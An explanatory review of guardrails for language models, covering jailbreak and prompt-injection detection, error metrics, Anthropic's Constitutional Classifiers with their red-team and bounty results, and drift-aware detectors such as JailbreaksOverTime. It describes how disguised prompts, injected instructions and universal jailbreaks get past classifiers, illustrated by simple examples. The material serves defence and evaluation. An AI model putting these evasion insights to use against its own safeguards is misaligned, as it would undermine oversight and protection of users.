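# Detecting disguised prompts and enforcing plain-language rules on language models, compared with fixed classifiers

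## What a guardrail checks and how its errors are counted

A guardrail, or guard, is a check outside a language model that blocks or allows prompts going in or answers coming out. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around the training. A guardrail adds a barrier without changing the model it protects, which is called the target model.

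Many guardrails are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into a fixed set of categories such as violence or fraud. An attacker can evade them by altering a harmful prompt until it no longer resembles the training examples, and an operator may want to forbid something that no category covers. Two other approaches address these weaknesses. One looks for signs that someone has disguised a prompt, and the other has a model judge each text against rules written in plain language.

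### The path of a request

Suppose a user of a news app asks for a summary of an article. The app joins its own instructions, the request and the article into a single string, and an input check examines that string before the target model receives it. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test of such checks, describes the basic form, in which the check receives one string and returns a verdict, or a score that the operator turns into a verdict. The check has no access to the answer and keeps no record of earlier requests. The target model receives a passed prompt unaltered and doesn't run on a blocked one, which saves the computation needed to generate an answer. *NeuroFilter* (2026) gives this saving as a key reason to filter at the input. The drawback is that an input check has to predict whether the answer will be harmful, and a prompt that looks alarming may lead to a harmless answer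 or a refusal.

Some guards work inside the target model while it processes the prompt, and compare its internal activity with patterns typical of attacks. Wang, Ji and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, that customers can't use these guards on models they can reach only over a remote connection, because the guards need access to the model's internals.

An output check examines the target model's answer before the user sees it, so it has direct evidence of what the model did. If it blocks the answer, the user gets a stock refusal. Some output checks, such as Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, judge the answer together with the prompt that led to it. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a combined defence that flagged or filtered 5.7% of harmless retrieved documents. Most of the flagged or filtered documents contained sentences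 that read like commands, as technical manuals often do. Checking the model's response let the defence recover from overly strict input filtering. Output checks make the user wait longer, because the target model must write the answer before the check can judge it.

Either check can miss an attack spread over several messages that are each harmless on their own. Wang and colleagues therefore treat guards that receive the whole conversation as a separate group.

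### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies it as an attack by the system's own user. For example, suppose a library has trained its chatbot never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A reader could jailbreak the chatbot by asking for a quiz on the last chapter, with an answer key that names the culprit.

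A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that a model reads, meant to change the model's task. It works because an application joins trusted instructions and untrusted data into one string. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summarising bot that receives the text of the American Declaration of Independence. Someone has added an instruction at the end to print the word "Injected", and the bot prints it instead of a summary. A guard that checks only for harmful content would pass both the prompt and the output because neither is harmful, even though the bot failed to summarise the text.

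Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, counts it as one, while the programmer Simon Willison (2024) says on his blog that the two differ and complains that people keep using one term for the other. Jacob and colleagues list this confusion among the possible causes of false alarms in existing detectors. Which type of guard performs better can also depend on the attack. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of guards, general-purpose models usually caught more jailbreaks than specialised detectors did. On prompt injection, however, a specialised detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks while flagging 0.3% of harmless texts, and no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2% of attacks.

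Prompt injection also limits how much protection any check on text can provide. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to concentrate on fixed, non-AI safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and not to rely only on keeping malicious content away from the model.

### Two senses of mutation

"Mutating" a prompt has opposite meanings in papers on attack and papers on defence. An attacker mutates a harmful prompt into a disguised prompt by changing its characters, wording or format so that a filter fails to recognise the request.

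Some guards test a prompt by altering copies of it. SmoothLLM, one of the guards in the survey by Wang and colleagues, makes small random changes to several copies of a prompt, collects the target model's answer to each, and uses a vote over the answers to decide whether the original was an attack. The method relies on the fact that many attack prompts work only in their exact form, whereas a model can usually still answer a harmless question that contains a typing error. Later guards such as JailGuard also paraphrase or translate the copies. Each altered copy is called a variant, and the procedure that makes it is called a mutator. Because the target model may have to answer every variant, this kind of testing can take several times as much computation as a single answer.

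### Three designs

A fixed classifier learns from labelled examples. Its developers draw up a list of categories, gather texts for each, and train a model to sort new texts into those categories. The list strongly affects the verdicts. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three such classifiers on 257,210 sentences that four simpler filters had let through. Of the sentences that Llama Guard marked unsafe, 68.6% fell under intellectual property or privacy. For MD-Judge, which was trained on a different list, 75.1% fell under representation and toxicity. Qwen3Guard's verdicts were spread over illegal acts, political topics, sexual content and unethical acts. Developers normally have to retrain a classifier to add a category. This is true even of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which start from written rules, because the rules shape the training examples but are not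 part of the finished classifier's input.

A detector of disguised prompts examines a prompt's form more than its topic. It may measure how improbable the text is, undo common alterations before classifying it, or compare the target model's answers to variants of the prompt. Unusual form is weak evidence of harm. Every dedicated jailbreak detector in *BELLS-O* flagged, on average, more than a quarter of the harmless requests that the testers had written to look like jailbreaks, and one, Lakera Guard, flagged 81.9%. *BELLS-O* counts these flags as errors, but an operator who wants to catch every attempt at disguise might count them as successes. A detector's score therefore depends on whether the test labels prompts by disguise or by harm.

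A policy-reading guard takes a written policy and checks whether a prompt or answer complies with it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. A bank could write that its assistant may explain how mortgages work but may not recommend a particular one, and could later change the rule by editing the sentence. Guards that use a language model as judge can explain their verdicts, but Wang and colleagues expect them to need much more computation than small classifiers. Llama Guard is also a language model, but it sorts unsafe text into harm categories instead of checking it against a written policy.

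A clearly written policy can still be impossible to enforce without error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any finite string. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Error rates for real guards have to be measured in tests, because the proof doesn't provide them.

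### Measures of error

Most guards give each text a score and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold the operator chooses. Testers then compare the flags with the true labels to compute four measures.

- Recall = flagged attacks ÷ all attacks
- False positive rate = flagged harmless texts ÷ all harmless texts
- Precision = flagged attacks ÷ all flagged texts
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

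F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Some papers report the share of attacks that the guard misses, which is 1 minus recall. Wang and colleagues distinguish this share from the attack success rate, which counts only the attacks that pass the guard and draw a harmful answer from the target model. A low attack success rate may therefore result as much from the target model's refusals as from the guard.

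Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate. A single F1 describes only the chosen threshold, as *BASIS* (2026) points out, so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) scores detectors on two abilities: ranking attacks above harmless prompts, and deciding at a fixed threshold which prompts to block. A detector can rank prompts well and still block too many harmless ones. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out test data, yet it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related topics that they took from public collections. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because most of the false alarms scored far above any reasonable threshold. On their full set of difficult harmless prompts, 62.8% scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. At no threshold did any of the three detectors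 they trained reach both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. Shire and Kim picked these prompts to provoke errors, so the one-third rate is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

### Why rare attacks lower precision

Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks. A guard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the attacks and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, producing 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 8%. The table compares these results with the same guard's results, at the same threshold, on a test set that is half attacks.

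| | Test set: 1,000 attacks, 1,000 harmless | Live traffic: 100 attacks, 99,900 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 10 | 999 |
| Missed attacks | 100 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Accuracy, the share of all texts that the guard judges correctly, does not reveal the problem in either column. On the live traffic, a guard that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

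Recall depends only on how the guard treats attacks, and the false positive rate only on how it treats harmless texts. Precision mixes the two groups, so it changes with their proportions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use the general formula, in which *a* is the share of attacks in the traffic, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate:

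precision = *aR* ÷ (*aR* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

When *a* is very small, *F* has nearly all the weight in the denominator. For half of the alarms in the example to be true, with recall still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

Precision calculated from measured error rates also falls as attacks become rarer. For the detector with an F1 above 0.98, Shire and Kim calculated a precision of 0.893 with nine harmless prompts for every attack, and 0.070 with 999. Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that score the record of an AI agent's finished session. One ranked a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time, but it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions contained attacks. They also examined eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both kinds of session, attacks or anomalies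 made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens after the guardrail flags a prompt. If an analyst reviews each flagged prompt, precision determines how much of that work is wasted. If the guardrail blocks flagged prompts automatically, the false positive rate matters more to users. In the example, the guardrail refuses 1 in 100 harmless prompts, regardless of how many attacks arrive.

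For these reasons, some researchers fix a very low false positive rate and report recall at that rate. At a rate of 0.1%, Jacob and colleagues measured 65.3% recall for their own detector and 9.4% for PromptGuard, the best earlier detector they tested. On the 100,000 prompts above, their detector would raise about 65 true alarms and PromptGuard about 9, each with about 100 false alarms.

A guard's false positive rate depends on which harmless texts are in the test. With attacks still at 2%, the detector that Abbasi and colleagues studied had a precision of 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 0.039 when they all resembled attacks. Recall likewise depends on which attacks are in the test. Shire and Kim took their attacks from a fixed collection, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge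 of the defence. An attacker who studies a guard may get past it far more often than the attacks in its published tests did.

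## A classifier trained from written rules: Constitutional Classifiers

### How a fixed classifier is built

Meta's Llama Guard is a simple example of how developers build a fixed classifier. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) defines six categories of unsafe text: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. The researchers took opening messages from an existing dataset and generated answers with one of Meta's models. Meta's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers. The researchers used three-quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and only 89 under self-harm, so the test set probably contained about 22 self-harm prompts.

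Inan and colleagues trained Llama 2, a general language model, for about one pass through the examples. The resulting guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any violated categories. The probability of the first word serves as its score.

Llama Guard receives its category list as part of its input, so an operator can edit the list without retraining the model. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe", which taught the model to disregard harms missing from the list.

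Replacing the list has a smaller effect. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which uses different categories, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This metric summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, and 0.872 when the input also included two to four examples per category. It scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set. The two datasets may differ in difficulty, so unfamiliar categories may not explain the whole gap. Switching to OpenAI's list without examples raised the score by only 0.010, either because the two lists overlap or because the verdicts depended mostly on the original training.

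For a larger change, training an existing classifier further works better than starting again. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, another moderation dataset, to match a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

### From written rules to training examples

Labelling thousands of texts by hand is slow, so Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generates most of the examples from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls these rules a constitution, meaning a list, in ordinary language, of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. In the paper's constitution for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes the chemistry of cooking and the colours of fireworks. The allowed list also includes counterfeiting money, because this classifier covers only chemical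 weapons.

A language model without refusal training writes requests for the entries on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues then augment the examples by adding altered copies with the same labels. They translate and reword the texts, vary the instructions that accompany them, and apply known jailbreak techniques. A question about why bread rises remains harmless in French or in formal English. The altered copies train the classifier to judge a text's meaning despite changes in its form. In the paper's experiments, recall at a fixed false positive rate generally rose with more kinds of alteration and more training data.

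The training set also includes ordinary harmless texts collected from contractors. For one prototype, Sharma and colleagues added attacks written by a language model. They left these out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples generated by the same process were too similar to the forbidden categories.

The researchers then train two classifiers, both starting from Claude models. The input classifier examines the prompt and gives its verdict by predicting the next words of a text. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the coded messages contain, so it detects one form of disguise as well as harm.

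The output classifier examines only the answer. It produces a score after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and can stop an answer before it is finished. For an answer of *T* tokens, its training minimises

loss = *λ* × *L*<sub>text</sub> + Σ *L*(*y*, *p<sub>t</sub>*), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*.

Here *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the estimated probability of harm after *t* tokens. The penalty *L* is −log *p<sub>t</sub>* for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. *L*<sub>text</sub> is the usual next-token prediction loss, and *λ* sets its weight. During training, *p<sub>t</sub>* gradually shifts from the current token's score to the highest score so far, to match how the guard is used, where one high score is enough to end the answer.

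Finally, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats.

The finished input classifier receives a fixed template with a general description of its task, but not the constitution's lists, which affect it only through training. In one experiment, adding examples generated from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained other harmless texts. Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers worked better when they started from a base model than from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. They suspect that the earlier training had taught the model a different definition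 of harm.

### What human attackers found

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. Each had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. A language model graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

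None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Many of the best-scoring attacks exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test showed that a guard could resist a long attack, but with a refusal rate few operators would accept. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the recorded attacks. The result on recorded attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than the original test, because the participants had designed those attacks against the prototype.

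A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of a random sample of the participants' queries, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks. He argued that an attack that works on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their focus with a simple model of a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a user succeeds at a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Based on their best participant, they assume that a jailbreak of the guarded model yields a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise. The chance of success per step is then

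0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the process falls from about 7.7% without the guard (0.95<sup>50</sup>) to about 0.0002% with it (0.77<sup>50</sup>). Over five steps, it falls only from 77% to 27%. This calculation supports Sharma and colleagues' position for long processes and Willison's for short ones. It treats the steps as independent and leaves out follow-up questions, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge could help a user recover from a bad answer.

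Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, had found a universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers.

### Automated tests

For the automated tests, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers on the chemical-weapons constitution. They built jailbreak attempts around ten questions and held out 5,681 that used alterations absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86%, for Claude with its ordinary safety training, to below 5%. The test measured how well they handled new forms of attack, but its ten questions cover only a small part of the subject.

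The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. They increased computation by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also tested a larger Claude model as a guard without special training, using instructions alone, instructions with written reasoning before the verdict, and instructions with 32 examples. All three versions stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary traffic and required more computation than the trained classifiers. This comparison supports training over prompting for a single narrow subject that changes slowly, though it used models from 2024.

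The refusal rate was low on general traffic but higher for people who asked about chemistry. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26% of those from GPQA, a test with much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness.

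### Judging the prompt and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system. Further testing had shown that attackers could evade classifiers that judged the prompt and the answer separately. These attacks also made the target model less capable. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% in one example and to 32.3% in another. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this difference suggests attackers could find methods that damage the answers less.

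An exchange classifier replaced the two separate classifiers. It judges the answer together with the prompt as the target model writes. Attackers found high-risk jailbreaks less than half as often per attempt as before. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it succeeded on more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

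### A cheap check before a costly one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small classifier screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The screen can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But the larger classifier never examines an attack that the screen misses. If the screen flags 95% of attacks and the larger classifier flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% of all attacks.

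Suppose that the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The screen cost about a third as much and sent on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost per exchange was

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

The screen accounted for about 77% of this. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers the target model already computes while writing an answer:

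*p<sub>t</sub>* = *σ*(*w* · *h<sub>t</sub>* + *b*)

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the list of internal values, or activations, at token *t*. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and *σ* converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in use, to keep one odd token from causing an alarm. They estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

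In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The probe itself uses almost no compute, so the system averages about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of what the earlier cascade used. For exchanges that reach the larger classifier, the final score is a weighted average of both results, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe and a separate classifier tended to make different errors, and combining them let through fewer attacks than using either one alone.

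The table shows the results Cunningham and colleagues report for the four systems. It gives added computation as a percentage of what the first-generation design added.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Rate per million | Added computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
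| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The added computation fell sharply. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. In 198,000 attempts, people found one high-risk jailbreak, compared with about four expected at the first design's rate and about two at the rate of the cascade without a probe. Chance could explain either difference. The target models also varied, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the two cascades.

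Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. Nobody found one in the bounty for the cascade without a probe either, but experts outside that programme later found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. Better-equipped attackers might therefore succeed even when bounty participants don't.

Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different measurements. Cunningham and colleagues found that their version of the first design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement is much smaller. They measured the 0.05% on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted every refused query, harmful or not.

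### Deployments in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much stricter filters. Flagged requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after the announcement, but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that standard cancer terminology triggered the filters for an immunologist.

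According to IlSoftware.it, Anthropic had expected the switch to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. This ceiling is a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, but the figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many queries and the Fable filters also cover cybersecurity. The complaints do show that the paper's low refusal rate doesn't carry over to every deployment of Anthropic's filters.

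A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Better training of the classifier would not have prevented this deployment failure. Sharma and colleagues had a smaller failure of this kind in their bounty, when a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

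Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess each conversation after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5 this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. For high-priority conversations, it flagged 94%. These detection rates measure agreement with another classifier, which makes its own errors. A 1% false positive rate would be high for a system that refuses requests, but these assessments only mark conversations for review, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards for blocking.

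### What a new rule requires

Suppose the constitution had left out fireworks, and the classifier blocked school questions about their colours. Adding a line to the allowed list would be quick, but it would not change any verdicts until the developers had generated questions and answers about fireworks, removed poor examples, made altered copies, retrained the classifiers and set the thresholds again. They would then need to repeat the tests, because fixing one error can introduce others. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives this way, adding allowed categories that an earlier version had blocked too often and then retraining.

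An operator can raise the threshold without retraining, but this makes the guard more lenient on every subject. Policy-reading guards avoid the retraining.

The successor system also depends on one particular target model, because its probe uses that model's activations. Even if the rules stay the same, replacing the model means training a new probe, and new kinds of attack can also make retraining necessary.

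## Keeping a classifier current as attacks change: JailbreaksOverTime

### Distribution shift

A classifier is reliable only on texts that resemble its training examples. Distribution shift is a change, after training, in the mix of texts the classifier receives. Kinds of text that were rare or absent in training become common, though the correct label for any given text stays the same.

Attackers reword a jailbreak when it stops working, and later versions gradually become less like the one in the training set. They also invent methods that aren't derived from anything in that set. Harmless traffic changes too, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on one collection of harmless prompts may then give a false positive rate the operator didn't intend.

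Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaptiveGuard* that a frozen Llama Guard model caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% to 50% of disguised copies, depending on the disguise.

Ordinary tests often miss this problem because their training and test prompts come from the same collections. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same collections, a probe ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held each collection out of training in turn, the figure fell to 91.2%. Some collections contain only attacks and others only harmless texts, so a probe can score well by recognising the collection, for example from the layout of an email. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not eliminate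 the drop.

However, a lower score on new prompts doesn't prove that attacks have changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that even the guard with the smallest gap did 6.5% worse on novel prompts than on published ones. But some guards may have been trained on the published prompts, which would have inflated their scores on those prompts. Measuring the effect of time requires dated prompts.

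### Ten months of dated prompts

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from the WildChat collection. Piet and colleagues generated an answer to each prompt, read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a filter marked as toxic, and found 54 jailbreaks among them.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreak templates, which are reusable prompts with a gap for the harmful request. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site and kept 76 templates. They had no record of how often people used each template, so they estimated its popularity from the votes.

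For each day they drew ten templates at random, using one of two rules with equal probability. One rule represents novices, who pick well-known templates, and the other represents experienced users, who follow trends. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the number of upvotes minus downvotes for template *i*, its weight is

- for novices, *φ<sub>i</sub>* = max(*v<sub>i</sub>*, 0)
- for experienced users, *φ<sub>i</sub>* = max(d*v<sub>i</sub>*/d*t*, 0)

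The chance of drawing a template is its weight divided by the total weight. If three templates have 60, 30 and 10 net votes, a novice picks the first with 60% probability. If the same templates are gaining one, zero and nine votes a day, an experienced user picks the third with 90% probability.

About 900 more jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of forum posts. Many of its labels were wrong, so Piet and colleagues relabelled it by hand. They paired almost every template with a different harmful request so that a classifier could not succeed by memorising requests.

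The dates of most of the jailbreaks are therefore simulated. The average JailbreakChat template appears about 40 times, so a classifier that has learned a template can recognise many later copies. This probably makes the dataset easier than traffic in which attackers keep changing their wording. Piet and colleagues limited the dataset to single messages, mostly written by people, and assumed that attackers do not design their prompts to evade the detector.

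### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Piet and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters as a classifier, using human labels for the first month of prompts. They left one copy without further training, and over the next nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The researchers updated another copy by self-training. Each week they used the latest version of the classifier to label the new prompts, added these to the training set as if every label were correct, and retrained the classifier. For comparison, they retrained a third copy on the true labels, which would be too expensive in practice because people would have to label every prompt.

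| Classifier | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, self-training reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 4.2% to 0.3%. In the final month, the frozen classifier caught 94.5% of jailbreaks, while the self-trained one still caught 99.7%. At that rate, fewer than 20 harmless prompts were flagged over the nine test months, so the exact recall depends on a few prompts.

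Self-training worked because the templates changed slowly. A classifier that recognises one week's wording will usually label a slight rewording correctly the next week, and training on that example prepares it for the next change. But the classifier also trains on its own mistakes. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than a frozen one. Retraining on true labels still gave 99.8%. Self-training on only the half of the prompts where the classifier's confidence was lowest also lowered recall, to 97.8%, even with a full month of initial labels.

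The method fails when attacks change suddenly. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained classifier on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the dataset, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. If the classifier labels a new kind of attack as harmless, the next version trains on that error.

### Keeping the template and changing the request

For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which they call active monitoring. It tests how a template affects a model, regardless of the template's wording, and needs no training on labelled jailbreaks.

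1. OpenAI's moderation classifier checks the target model's answer. If the answer is harmless, the test stops.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the suspected template from the request. It did this correctly in 95% of trials.
3. The detector inserts ten other requests into the template, one at a time. Each asks for a different kind of harm, and models normally refuse all ten.
4. Another small model, Mistral 7B, answers the ten prompts, and the moderation classifier identifies the kind of harm in each answer.
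5. The detector flags the template if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

A similar test of the quiz request that gets the library chatbot to reveal a novel's ending would keep the wording and insert ten novels, each from a different genre. If the chatbot reveals endings from five or more genres, the wording defeats the rule in general. If it ignores the new titles and keeps revealing the original ending, all ten answers belong to one genre. A test that counts kinds of harm, instead of harmful answers, would not treat this second case as a general defeat of the rule. SmoothLLM does the reverse, changing the wording and keeping what is asked for.

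Active monitoring flagged 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, with a false positive rate of 1%. It flagged only 81.5% of all jailbreaks, because the test stops when the first answer is harmless. The self-trained classifier did better on the dataset, but active monitoring caught far more of the successful attacks of the two unfamiliar kinds (51% and 79%). Active monitoring needs only a template that works, so it can catch attacks that don't resemble the training examples a text classifier relies on.

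It misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because these fail when the request changes. It also raises false alarms when Mistral answers a plain harmful request without any jailbreak, or when the moderation classifier flags a harmless text because of a word such as "wound".

The experiment requires 11 model calls for each suspected prompt, one to separate the template and ten to answer the new prompts, followed by ten moderation checks. The first step spares most harmless traffic this work, but it also delays the test until the target model has answered. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the test to find new attacks for analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the classifier's training set. Rechecking every prompt the classifier had passed with the test raised recall on the dataset only from 99.8% to 99.9%, and raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

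A newer method looks for unfamiliar attacks without generating extra answers. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, examine a stream of attack prompts and test whether any known source could have produced it. A source is an attack method applied to a particular target model. For each prompt *x* and each known source *k*, they compare the target model's activations with stored examples. The value *p<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is roughly the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual for that source as the new prompt. The evidence for a new source after prompt *t* is

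*C<sub>t</sub>* = min<sub>*k*</sub> (1/10) Σ −log *p<sub>k</sub>*(*x<sub>r</sub>*), summed over *r* = *t* − 9 to *t*.

A small *p<sub>k</sub>* adds a large amount to the sum. Because *C<sub>t</sub>* takes the minimum across sources, it is high only if even the best-matching source fits the last ten prompts poorly. The detector raises an alarm when *C<sub>t</sub>* reaches a threshold three times in a row. The system then sends every prompt in the stream for stricter review.

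This detector found 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream found 64.8%. Each version, when added to either of two existing guards, caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. The experiments used streams of attacks, so an operator would first need a way to separate suspicious prompts from ordinary traffic.

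### Rapid Response and what followed

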